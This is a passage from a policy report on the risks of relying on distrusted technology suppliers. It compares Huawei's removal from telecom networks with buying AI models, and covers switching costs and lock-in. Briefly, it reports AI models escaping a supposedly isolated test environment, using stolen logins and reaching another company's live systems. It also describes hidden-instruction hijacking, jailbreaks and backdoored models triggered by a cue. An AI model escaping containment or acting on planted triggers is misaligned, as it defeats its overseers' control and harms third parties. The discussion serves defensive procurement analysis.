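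Gilding reasoned that a network can respond very quickly only if it processes data close to the customer, and that it saves money only if software can run wherever it is cheapest. Gilding predicted that an operator that wants both will run sensitive functions all over the network and will be unable to govern them with certainty.

In its draft paper *Edge vs. Core* (2020), the American cyber agency CISA also recommended keeping untrusted equipment out of both the edge and the core of the network. But CISA concedes in the paper that edge computing is not part of the core, that a problem at the edge may not reach the core, and that operators already limit damage by dividing their networks into compartments.

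Britain's rules can still work when some sensitive functions move towards the edge of the network, because they apply to those functions wherever they run. They also keep high-risk vendors out of the shared computing systems that run them. But as more functions move outwards, the operator has more boundaries to protect and can buy less equipment from the high-risk vendor. The safeguard works best in the early years of 5G, when operators have mainly added faster radios, and weakens as they start using 5G's distinctive features.

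Even a perfect boundary does not stop whoever controls the radios from switching them off, and Gilding points out that this was already true of 4G.

### What tests of Chinese models can find

AI buyers draw a similar boundary when they decide which files, passwords and tools a model may use. They can first check the results of government tests. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its first major test of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The test compared three DeepSeek models with four leading American models on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of questions and tasks.

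American models did better than DeepSeek's on nearly all the tests run by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. DeepSeek's models were also far easier to hijack, meaning an attacker could take control of them by hiding instructions in material they read. Users could more easily talk them out of their safety rules, and they repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party claims four times as often as the American models. CAISI belongs to a government that wants other countries to buy American AI, so buyers should want to see these results repeated elsewhere. They can also test for hijacking themselves.

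Later tests mostly measured ability. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 scored 74 per cent on a common software engineering test, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81 per cent. On a cybersecurity test, V4 scored only 32 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent. In the simple model, these results help a buyer estimate *a*, the extra value of the better system, but they are of very little use for estimating *h*, the chance of political trouble.

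*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (23 July 2026) describes joint tests by the British and American governments. The testers asked the model to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest models. The network had no defenders, and the testers had built in a route for attackers.

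The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. This matters to governments worried about criminals using the model, but a hospital learns little from it about whether the model will harm the hospital itself.

Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3's parameters, and the way it was hosting the model limited which tests the two institutes could run. AISI, the British institute, planned to test the model again once the parameters were public.

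Open parameters solve one of HCSEC's problems. A laboratory can test one copy of a model, and every buyer can then confirm that it has the same copy by comparing a short digital fingerprint of the files. But inspectors have no equivalent of source code to read. Kimi K3 consists of 2.8 trillion numbers, and nobody can work out everything the model will do by reading them.

Testers therefore have to watch how a model behaves, and a maker could exploit that by training the model to work normally except when a particular cue appears in its input. Researchers have built models like this, and the hidden behaviour can survive ordinary safety checks. Someone other than the maker could also tamper with a model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that attackers are already poisoning public collections of code, and warn that the poisoned code could end up in the training data of new models.

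The statistical rule of three shows the limits of testing. If a model gives 1,000 harmless answers in a row, the buyer can be fairly confident that it misbehaves on fewer than 0.3 per cent of similar requests. An agency that sends it 100,000 requests a month could still get up to 300 bad answers. The rule also works only if the test questions resemble the real ones. Someone who plants a hidden cue to trigger bad answers will choose one that testers are unlikely to try, so even a million clean answers might not rule it out.

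Testing finds faults more easily when nobody has tried to hide them. DeepSeek's political slant was easy to measure because testers could guess which subjects to ask about. The AI tests have a similar limit to HCSEC's work, which found a great deal of carelessness but could not rule out deliberate sabotage.

Buyers without a laboratory often rely on what suppliers tell them, an even weaker safeguard. In *Disclosure or Marketing*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a 23-question form that more than 300 American public bodies use to vet AI products. They interviewed 19 people who write or read the forms and examined 39 completed ones. Many suppliers treated the form as advertising, and their answers often lacked the detail on design and testing that a buyer needed. These were ordinary suppliers with no reason to conceal sabotage. Kuehnert and colleagues think the forms are useful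 for starting a conversation, if the buyer then tests the product or has a third party do so.

### Limiting what a model can do

Tests cannot rule out hidden faults in a model, so the remaining safeguard is to limit the harm the model could do. An agency can run it on machines with no outside connection, give it only the files it needs, and have a person approve any important action. With these limits, a hidden fault in a model that sorts forms would only cause sorting errors, but one in a model that writes the agency's software could spread into other systems, so the person approving the code has to check it carefully.

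Woodward and Rogoyski think much of the near-term cyber risk from AI comes from poor containment, which any organisation can work on without owning a leading model, though they also describe how hard it is to get right. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment it believed was isolated. They obtained login details, found an unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but nobody had planted a cue. A ministry with a small computing team should test its barriers before trusting them, since even a leading laboratory can misjudge its own isolation.

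### Where the model runs

A buyer can get a model in three main ways: by using the supplier's service, by paying a domestic cloud company to run it, or by downloading an open-weight model to its own machines. The table shows how far each option closes the five channels of political risk, assuming that the domestic company is locally owned and that the buyer's machines are isolated from the internet.

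| Channel | Supplier's own service | Domestic cloud | Open weights on the buyer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled access | Open: the supplier holds the data | Mostly closed, unless the supplier's staff can log in | Closed |
| Sabotage | Open: any update could carry it | Partly closed: the host can test updates first, but hidden behaviour may remain | Partly closed: the copy does not change, but hidden behaviour may remain |
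| Cut-off | Open | Partly closed: a licensed model can lapse, and the host can stop the service | Closed for the copy the buyer holds, but new versions may not follow |
| Usage restriction | Open: the supplier can enforce its rules | Partly closed: the licence and the model's trained refusals still apply | Partly closed: the supplier cannot switch the model off, but its licence and trained refusals remain |
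| Ban | Open | Open | Open |

Downloading a model prevents most of what the supplier and its government could do after the sale, but not a ban. The licence can matter too; Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3 under custom terms, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

The entries in the domestic cloud column depend on who owns and maintains the cloud. If the host is the local branch of a foreign company, its parent's government may still be able to demand the data, which was the French senators' concern about Microsoft. If the host is local but needs the supplier's engineers to fix faults, those engineers may have the access the buyer wanted to deny them. The NCSC saw a similar danger in Huawei's managed services, in which the company helps run an operator's network. It told operators to have plans to leave these services immediately,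 and advised the government to consider a legal ban.

A host can have its own staff watch the supplier's engineers, but a supervisor who knows the system less well than the engineer may not recognise a harmful command. Supervision therefore works best when the host's staff could do the repair themselves, in which case the host hardly needs the supplier's engineers. Gilding's point about a failing network also applies, because supervisors are under most pressure to approve a change when the service is down.

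In the simple model, if compelled access and cut-off make up three fifths of the 0.5 per cent monthly hazard, a buyer that removes both by running the AI at home cuts the hazard to 0.2 per cent. The loss at which the risky supplier stops being worthwhile then rises from £200m to £500m. But the buyer must pay for the machines and may have to accept a weaker AI. If the expense and the weaker AI together cut the monthly advantage over the trusted alternative from £1m to £0.4m, the break-even loss falls back to £200m.

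## What it costs to exclude a supplier or wait for another

A buyer can pay extra to run a distrusted supplier's model on its own machines, but if it excludes the supplier, it has to do without the model. Those who would buy the most capable system now think governments underestimate the cost of exclusion. Telecom networks are a good test of that claim, because operators in Britain and the United States have removed working Huawei equipment from their masts and paid to replace it.

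### Britain's bill for removing Huawei

In January 2020 the British government finished a long review of how to handle high-risk telecom vendors and how to give operators more suppliers to choose from, as Morgan (2020) told Parliament in *UK telecommunications*. Ministers decided to restrict Huawei rather than ban it, and excluded it from the network core. They gave operators until 2023 to reduce Huawei's share of the access network (the outer part that phones connect to) to 35 per cent, according to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020).

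Even the cap meant a lot of work for some operators. After the ban, the technology chiefs of BT and Vodafone told the UK Parliament that Huawei supplied about two-thirds of BT's 4G radio network and a third of Vodafone's.

The American sanctions of May 2020 then cut Huawei off from the technology it used to make its chips. On 14 July the new culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, told MPs that operators must stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove what they had by the end of 2027 (Dowden, 2020, *Oliver Dowden – 2020 Statement on Huawei*). He also said what each step would cost.

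| Decision | Extra cost | Extra delay to 5G |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 limits | Up to £1bn | One year |
| Ban on buying new 5G equipment | Up to £500m | One more year |
| Removal by 2027 | Hundreds of millions of pounds | Some further delay |
| Total | Up to £2bn | Two to three years |

About half of the total usually quoted as the price of banning Huawei came from the January compromise, which capped its role. Moving from that cap to full exclusion added up to £1bn and another year or two. A partial limit can therefore cost a buyer much of what a full ban would.

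The total also combines the cost of excluding a supplier with the cost of replacing one already in use, because British operators had already built networks around Huawei. An operator choosing its first supplier would have had nothing to remove, and would have faced only any higher prices or worse performance from the other suppliers.

The £2bn also leaves out what customers lost by getting 5G two or three years late. Warman (2020), in *Telecommunications*, a written answer from a junior minister, explained that the figure was an estimate of the operators' additional costs. Warman's defence was that an insecure network would also lose users and economic value.

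The simple model gives a rough idea of whether the ban was worth it. Spread over ten years, the £2bn cost of exclusion comes to £200m a year. The best guess for the hazard rate, based on forty years without a known incident, was 2.4 per cent a year. At that rate, exclusion is worth the cost if an event would cost Britain more than about £8.3bn. At the upper bound of 7.5 per cent, the threshold falls to about £2.7bn. Losing a large part of the mobile network during a war could plausibly cost either amount. But including a substantial cost for the delay to 5G would raise both thresholds, and Dowden gave no estimate of that cost.

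### Forecasts and what came after

In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), MPs questioned Huawei, Samsung, Vodafone and BT five days before the ban. Vodafone said that cutting Huawei's share below the 35 per cent cap would cost £1bn to £5bn. BT warned that removing Huawei entirely would cost billions, significantly delay 5G and probably cause blackouts, according to *Political Monitor 10/07/2020* (2020), a summary by the internet providers' trade body, ISPA. Vodafone's upper figure is two and a half times what the government soon estimated for the whole industry.

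Both companies had good reason to give large figures, since ministers were about to decide and the operators would pay. But the figures weren't necessarily dishonest, because nobody had yet said how long operators would have, and a rushed removal would have cost far more. The government's estimate was also changing. Around the start of July, Dowden had put the total cost at roughly £1.5bn, including about £500m for BT (ISPA's *Political Monitor 03/07/2020*, 2020).

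BT's later figures are much lower than "billions". City AM's *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m* reported that BT's networks chief, Howard Watson, told a conference the ban had cost the company £500m. This is exactly the 2020 forecast, so it may be the old budget repeated. In March 2026 The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026) put the cost at hundreds of millions of pounds, which is consistent with Watson's figure. BT invests about £5bn a year, so if it spread £500m over the six years since the ban, the swap took less than 2 per cent of its annual investment.

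The predicted blackouts are harder to judge. RootMetrics has ranked BT's mobile network, EE, the best in Britain 25 times in a row, which would be unlikely if it had had widespread outages. But BT had more than seven years to do the work, and in 2022 ministers postponed two interim deadlines after finding that they could cause outages for a small number of operators delayed by the pandemic and supply problems (UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued*). BT still reportedly missed the later deadline for its core network, the end of 2023, which exposed it to fines of up to 10 per cent of revenue or £100,000 a day (ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network*, 2024).

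So the low bill is linked to the slow timetable. Dowden had warned MPs that a shorter deadline would raise the cost and the risk of disruption. BT's experience is good evidence about a seven-year removal, but it is of very little use to a buyer who has six months to do one.

Excluding Huawei delayed 5G, though nobody can observe how fast the networks would have grown with its equipment. Where a mast already carries Huawei's 2G, 3G or 4G equipment, engineers have to remove it before they can add another company's 5G radio. This "slowed us down considerably", a Vodafone executive said in DatacenterDynamics' *Vodafone's UK rip and replace of Huawei kit going to plan*. *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, January 2026) reports a similar explanation for London's poor 5G from Ben Poskaitis of the connectivity firm NetCov.

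Yet dependence on Huawei can't be the whole reason a network is late, because BT started with far more Huawei equipment than Vodafone and got ahead. Its 5G reached 89 per cent of the population by July 2025, the widest coverage of any British operator, and has since reached 90.5 per cent, according to BT Group's *Annual Report 2026* (2026).

By March 2026 BT had removed Huawei from its 5G radio network and most of its 4G network. Vodafone expected to finish by mid-2027, a few months before the legal deadline. Outsiders cannot easily check the other providers' progress. Ministers sent legal directions to 35 providers, but Ofcom, the telecom regulator, reports progress to the minister and holds no list of breaches, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026) reply. Ofcom's next two progress reports were due in 2026 and 2028, according to TechRadar's *BT reportedly misses deadline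 to ditch Huawei kit*.

Excluding Huawei has also reduced Britain's choice of suppliers, a loss that none of the estimates include. Dowden told MPs that Britain was in this position partly because the market had too few vendors, and he promised to bring in new ones. BT now splits its radio network equally between Ericsson and Nokia, and Ericsson supplies its core. Vodafone had picked Samsung to begin replacing Huawei at about 2,500 sites. After Vodafone merged with Three, the new company left Samsung out of its £2bn network upgrade, and the work now seems to have fallen to Nokia, according to TelecomTV's *Samsung squeezed out of VodafoneThree's £2bn UK network refresh*. In full-fibre broadband, Dowden knew of only one other supplier that was large enough, so he gave full-fibre operators a separate consultation and more time to stop buying from Huawei.

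### America paid its carriers, late

After telling US carriers to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, Congress provided $1.9bn to reimburse them because many were small and rural. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the regulator, then approved $4.98bn of the costs they submitted. This left a gap of $3.08bn, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026).

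When the FCC approved applications in 2022, the programme was $3.08bn short, so carriers could have only 39.5 per cent of their approved amounts, according to an April 2026 FCC notice. Work was slow, and Wireless Estimator's *"Rip and Replace" remains in limbo* reported that at one stage only five companies had finished. Carriers blamed a lack of money and shortages of equipment and labour, it said. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the $3.08bn. The agency did so in March 2025 and gave most carriers until 8 May 2026 to finish.

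Money helped a great deal. Carriers had certified 13 of the 126 projects as finished by the FCC's December 2025 report, and 53 by June 2026 (Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026)). Part of that increase is probably due to the deadline, because carriers have little reason to file paperwork early. Most of the remaining projects got extensions.

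Other obstacles remained even with full funding. In the latest updates, about 35 per cent of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17 per cent six months earlier. About 15 per cent were short of workers, and a similar share blamed the weather. Some were waiting for permits to work on federal land. When a government orders everyone to switch at once, they also have to compete for the same engineers and few suppliers.

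Recorded spending is still well below the estimates. By 29 May 2026 the FCC had approved claims of $1.49bn, about 30 per cent of the $4.98bn. Carriers submit claims after the work is done, so it is too early to call the estimates inflated. They may prove too low for some carriers, who say prices have risen since they applied. The FCC has raised its funding for most carriers to the full original estimate, and the carriers would presumably have to cover any cost above that.

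Small American carriers need more money than Britain's entire industry, partly because the American programme covers Huawei and ZTE equipment of every generation, while Britain's 2027 deadline covers only 5G. The American carriers also received public money, whereas British operators had to fund the work themselves. *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that the FCC repaid its loan in September 2026 from a spectrum auction that had raised $3.572bn in winning bids. The public still gave up $3bn that it could have spent on something else.

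The American funding shortfall shows the risk of deciding to exclude a supplier without funding the removal. For several years, carriers bore the expense and disruption of a removal programme while much of the suspect equipment stayed on the masts. In the simple model, a buyer in this position is already paying to leave the supplier but still faces the full hazard rate.

### How far behind the alternative is

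Switching AI suppliers doesn't require replacing equipment on masts, as switching telecom suppliers can, so what a buyer loses by excluding a supplier depends more on how good the alternative is. The trusted alternative is often an open-weight model that the buyer runs itself. Several groups have measured how far these models trail the best closed models, which are available only through their makers or the makers' partners.

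*Open-weight models* collects work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, including an estimate from October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* has figures from AISI, the British government's testers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated the most recent lag from the scores of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

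| Measured by | Measure | Lag of the leading open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmarks | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index of ability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

These numbers come from different tests, so the table does not show a trend. AISI found in its own tests that the cybersecurity gap, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since narrowed.

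*How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are kept secret. One likely explanation is that developers train towards the tests they can see. If so, a buyer who relies on public scores will underestimate the gap on its own files, which developers haven't seen either.

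The gap also depends on whom the buyer distrusts. Raschka's three-month lag is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A European ministry that wants protection from the US government can keep the lag to three months by running a Chinese model on isolated machines. An American agency that cannot use Chinese models, but wants a model no supplier can withdraw, has to accept the six-month lag.

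Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their own users, while open models take over more repetitive automation. If so, an agency that processes standard forms would lose little by excluding the leading closed labs.

### Why a lag costs less than a gap

Telecom delays and AI lags are easy to confuse because both are measured in months. A town that waits two years for 5G goes without it in the meantime, but an agency whose AI trails the best by six months still has a working system, about as good as the best one was half a year ago.

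Suppose that the best AI system is worth £5m a month to an agency, and that progress adds £0.3m to that figure every month. An agency with no system loses £5m a month. With a lag of *g* months, it loses the progress made in those months:

*g* × £0.3m.

A three-month lag costs £0.9m a month and a six-month lag costs £1.8m a month. In the simple model, these amounts are *a*, the extra value of the risky supplier. At a hazard rate of 0.5 per cent a month, the agency should accept the risky supplier if a political event would cost less than £180m with the three-month lag, or £360m with the six-month lag. If the alternative were no system, the limit would be £1bn.

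The formula assumes smooth progress, but for many jobs a model is either reliable enough to use or it isn't. If the leading model learns to find a certain kind of flaw reliably in March and the trusted one in September, the agency goes without that ability for six months and loses nothing afterwards. It waits again each time the leading model learns a new job first. How much this matters depends on how much of the agency's work needs the most capable models, which is probably a small share for most public bodies.

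Cyber defence is the usual exception, but even there a better model may not be what defenders most need. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Attackers can download the same model, so a software maker in that position might gain more from shipping its fixes a week sooner than from using a model six months newer.

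Buyers also have to count installation time. The French health ministry's wait of five to eight months meant having no platform at all, because the French host needed that long to get ready. This kind of delay is much closer to having no network than to having a less capable system. Buyers comparing quotes should ask each supplier whether a delay would leave them with no system or with a less capable one.

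### What early adopters gained

The argument for speed depends on early adopters doing better because they adopted early, and there is very little evidence of that. The best case from telecoms is BT, whose technology chief, Greg McCall, told The Mainstream, "We built the first and best 5G network using a particular vendor." BT then removed that vendor, Huawei, and built the network again. It still leads on coverage, so starting early with Huawei doesn't seem to have hurt it, even though it paid twice. But BT is a big, rich operator that might have led anyway, and one case isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

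Most reports of gains from AI in 2025 and 2026 come from the firms that adopted it. These firms had picked the tools, nobody compared them with similar firms that waited, and firms whose projects failed had less reason to talk to reporters. The June 2026 suspension came too soon to measure anything, because Anthropic's newest models had been out for only three days. Otherwise it could have been a useful test, since customers lost the models for reasons unrelated to their own performance.

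Lindy chose to use a model some months behind the frontier when it moved to DeepSeek-V4, and it says it lost almost nothing except a little speed. Jon Gordner of Comment.io expected to lose more from the same trade than he saved. Each was judging a single company's work, so both may well be right.

A buyer can run its own test in a couple of weeks. It can give the risky system and the trusted alternative the same few hundred pieces of its own past work, have staff mark the results without knowing which system produced them, and estimate what the difference is worth in money. Even a test this small would give an agency about to sign a three-year contract a better estimate of *a* than any of the published averages.

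## Why changing supplier gets harder with time

An agency can compare two AI systems before it signs a contract, but repeating the test three years later may have little effect on which one it uses. By then its staff know one system, its software depends on it, and its security officials have approved no other. The simple model does not account for this because its exit cost *S* is constant.

Suppose instead that the exit cost, *S*, starts at £10m and grows by £5m a month as the agency moves more work onto the system. The system is still worth an extra £1m a month, the hazard rate is still 0.5 per cent a month, and an event would do £50m of damage on top of the exit cost. At the start, the expected loss is 0.5 per cent of £60m, or £0.3m a month. After 28 months it is 0.5 per cent of £200m, or £1m a month, which cancels the gain. After 36 months it is £1.2m a month, so the agency loses £0.2m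 a month by staying. Leaving would cost £190m, so the agency renews its contract with a supplier it would not choose if it were starting again.

The original purchase was still a good one, because the gains over the three years exceeded the expected losses. If the agency made a mistake, it was letting *S* grow.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) contains the best-known model of lock-in. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers, and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

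In the model as Puffert describes it in *Path Dependence*, a buyer gets 10 units of value from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other if nobody has adopted either. Every ten earlier adopters of a technology add one unit to its value for everyone.

If 18 of the first 30 buyers choose A and 12 choose B, the next buyer who prefers B would get 9.8 units of benefit from A and 11.2 from B, and so buys B. But A's lead may grow if several buyers who prefer A come next. Once 80 people have A and 58 have B, a buyer who prefers B gets 16 units from A and only 15.8 from B, and so buys A. When either technology leads by more than 20 buyers, everyone afterwards chooses it. Reaching that point takes about 440 buyers on average. Each technology is equally likely to win, and nobody can predict which will.

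In a second version, the market can settle on the worse technology. All buyers are alike, and B starts badly but improves faster.

| Earlier adopters of the technology | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first buyer takes A, because 10 is more than 4. That makes A even better for the second buyer, so no one ever buys B.

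Arthur (1983) concluded in an earlier version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, that small subsidies cannot shift a market once this has happened. Using the table's numbers, someone who wanted the market to use B would have to pay the first 20 buyers about 63 units in total to choose it, after which B would win without help. Once 90 people have adopted A, that person would have to pay the next 50 buyers about 380 units, six times as much.

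Arthur was describing whole markets, but departments within a government adopt software similarly. Each new department to adopt a system finds more colleagues who know it and more existing work to copy. The first choice may have depended on chance, such as which supplier was already on the central purchasing list.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, economists who have long disputed this theory, object that a company that owned B would not let it fail. As Puffert explains, they argue that the owner could sell below cost to the first buyers and recover the money later, whereas Arthur had assumed that nobody owned either technology. The objection is strong for AI, where rich companies own the leading models and can afford to give them away. But it requires someone to know early that B will turn out better, and Puffert points out that people choosing among new products often don't know this.

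### The typewriter dispute

The two sides have argued most about the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the layout to the inventor Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the letters to stop the metal arms of his typewriter from jamming. Remington began making the machine in 1873, and by 1880 there were probably no more than about 5,000 in the United States. Rival machines soon solved the jamming problem in other ways, and some had a more sensible layout.

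Touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s, happened to use Remington's keyboard. Offices then wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that offices owned. Other manufacturers adopted Remington's layout because they could change their keyboards cheaply, while typists could not easily relearn. David thought the industry had settled on the wrong system. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days.

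Liebowitz and Margolis found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was worse than the Dvorak layout in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), and restated their case in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). The Navy report comparing the layouts measured the two groups' starting speeds differently, which favoured the Dvorak layout. August Dvorak, who owned the patent on that layout, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and reportedly ran the experiment himself. A more careful government test in the 1950s retrained ten typists on the Dvorak layout. They needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speeds. When they and a group of QWERTY typists then had further training, the QWERTY typists improved faster.

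Later work has mostly disagreed with David about the keyboard itself. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran laboratory markets in 2009 and found no case of buyers staying with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, call QWERTY's inefficiency a misconception. But Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's explanation of how QWERTY won, which centered on who taught typing.

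The critics' best evidence also gives a buyer worried about politics reason to fear lock-in. The government's typists spent over 100 hours learning a keyboard that was no better, just to regain their original speed. An agency that must drop a supplier for political reasons is in the same position. It spends all the time and money that changing takes and may get nothing better, so lock-in can hurt it even if markets never choose the wrong product.

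### Cheap at first, dearer later

*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) describes how firms sell cheaply to win customers, then charge more once those customers find it hard to leave. A company may sell a printer below cost, for example, and make its money on the ink. In the simplest models, the early discount exactly offsets the later overcharging. Klemperer thinks buyers usually do worse, because firms that can rely on their existing customers compete less hard for other firms' customers. He concedes that there is little convincing evidence beyond a few laboratory experiments that support his view.

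Since 2025, AI companies have offered their models to US agencies for almost nothing. An agency can use Klemperer's reasoning to judge such an offer. Suppose one supplier charges £0.1m for the first year and a rival charges £2m every year. If switching to the rival after a year would cost the agency £3m, the first supplier could charge up to £3.5m a year for the next two years before switching would save money. At that price, the agency would pay £7.1m over three years, compared with £6m if it had chosen the rival at the start. If switching cost only £1m, the limit would be £2.5m a year and the three-year total would be £5.1m.

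A cheap introductory offer is generally worth taking if the discount, here £1.9m, is larger than the exit cost that builds up in the meantime. A supplier may charge less than it could, particularly if it wants more government work, but the agency should not count on that.

The rule covers only price rises. If the government bans the supplier, the agency has to pay the exit cost however large the discount was. When Trump told agencies to drop Anthropic's models, an agency that had built its work on nearly free access to Claude had saved on licence fees but still had to find the money and staff to move.

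According to Klemperer, the jump in price is clearest where a supplier negotiates with each customer separately, as in most government contracts. A company that has to charge everyone the same price cannot raise it for old customers without putting off new ones. An agency can get some of the same protection by insisting that its renewal price be no higher than what new customers pay.

### The federal computer study

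A buyer may return to the same supplier because switching is hard or because the buyer is satisfied. In *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, Greenstein (1990; journal version 1993) tried to tell these reasons apart for US federal agencies that bought mainframes, the large central computers of the time.

Greenstein compared the government's equipment inventories year by year to work out which office bought which computer between 1972 and 1983. He included only purchases by offices that already had computers from at most one maker, and only purchases from the five makers with enough sales to study: Burroughs, Control Data, Honeywell, IBM and Univac. That left 559 purchases in his main sample.

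His statistical model, a multinomial logit, gives each maker a score for each purchase. The score depends on such things as the size of the computer, the branch of government, and whether the maker already had a computer in that office. The chance that the office buys from maker *j* is

*e*^(score of *j*) ÷ the sum of *e*^(score) over all five makers.

For makers other than IBM, having a computer already installed added about 2.8 to the score. If five makers were otherwise equally attractive, each would have a 20 per cent chance of being chosen. If one of them already had a computer in the office, its chance would rise to about 81 per cent.

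The installed maker's advantage hardly depended on how much the office had already spent with it. Greenstein suggests this could be because the main costs of changing are one-off, such as training staff and setting up the operating system. If so, the exit cost would jump at the first purchase and then level off, and the steady growth of £5m a month in the example above would be wrong for this kind of product.

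Second, the advantage seemed to fade as equipment aged. Each year since the office's newest computer arrived cut the odds of a repeat purchase by about a sixth. But this effect almost disappeared when Greenstein added the computers of two firms that had left the industry, so the finding is tentative.

Third, about 90 per cent of IBM's private customers bought from it again, compared with about 56 per cent of the federal offices that had only IBM computers. Greenstein found that incompatibility explained most of the gap, which many people had blamed on Jack Brooks, a congressman who oversaw computer purchases and was said to hold up orders for IBM machines. Programs written for IBM's old 1400 series did not move easily to its newer 360 and 370 machines, so an office with the old series had to redo much of its work whichever maker it chose. These offices treated IBM almost like any other bidder.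 Offices that already had a 360 or 370 stayed with IBM about as often as other offices stayed with their own suppliers.

Greenstein admits he cannot fully separate switching costs from satisfaction, but satisfaction alone does not easily explain the difference between the two groups of IBM customers.

Agencies complained at the time that procurement rules ignored the cost of converting to another maker's computers and so led them into needless changes. Cabral and Greenstein (1990), in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, were not persuaded that governments should count those costs. Counting them protects the existing supplier. If conversion costs £5m and the buyer adds that to every rival's bid, the existing supplier can charge nearly £5m more than its rivals and still win. If the buyer ignores the cost, the existing supplier has to match its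 rivals' prices, but the buyer will sometimes switch and pay £5m for very little benefit.

Occasionally changing supplier keeps alternative suppliers in business and gives staff practice at moving, which is another reason for a buyer facing political risk to lean towards ignoring that risk.

### Cloud contracts

Many agencies now rent computing from cloud companies instead of buying mainframes. The Pentagon tried to choose a single cloud supplier through JEDI, a contract worth up to $10bn. Microsoft won it in 2019, and Amazon, the main losing bidder, sued. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 after years of litigation, and in 2022 replaced it with one shared by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

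Awarding the Pentagon's cloud contract to one company was meant to be simpler, but the losing bidder stood to lose so much that a lawsuit was worth the trouble. The Pentagon spent years without the contract as a result, which is a risk for any buyer in a hurry. Splitting the work among four companies gave each bidder less to lose and lets officials compare suppliers for each new order. It does much less to help them move a system that is already running. A team that has built its software on Microsoft's cloud still has to rebuild part of it to use Amazon's, even though the Pentagon has a contract with both.

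Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the wider cloud market for nearly two years and concluded that competition "is not working well" (*Summary of final decision*, 2025). British customers spent £10.5bn on cloud services in 2024, and Amazon Web Services and Microsoft each took between 30 and 40 per cent of it, according to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025). Spending had almost trebled since 2020, growing by nearly 30 per cent a year, so many customers probably have far more to move than when they first chose a provider.

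Less than 1 per cent of customers switch provider, the law firm Mills & Reeve reports in its summary of the findings. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, lists the CMA's reasons:

- Cloud companies charge customers to transfer their data out.
- Each company's services work through different interfaces, so software written for one needs changes to run on another.
- Moving a running system is complicated, and smaller businesses in particular rarely try it.

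As with the mainframes, some customers stay because they are happy, so a low switching rate doesn't show how many are trapped. But because hardly any have switched, most estimates of what switching would cost are untested.

The CMA's inquiry group recommended investigating whether Microsoft and Amazon should face special rules (*Cloud services market investigation*). The CMA has since accepted voluntary commitments on cloud services, according to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments*. Lower transfer charges would help with the first of the three obstacles but not the other two, which come from how customers have built their software.

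### What ties an agency to an AI model

An AI model stores none of the agency's files unless the agency puts them there, and people give it instructions in ordinary language. In principle, then, an agency should be able to replace a model more easily than a cloud. Four things get in the way:

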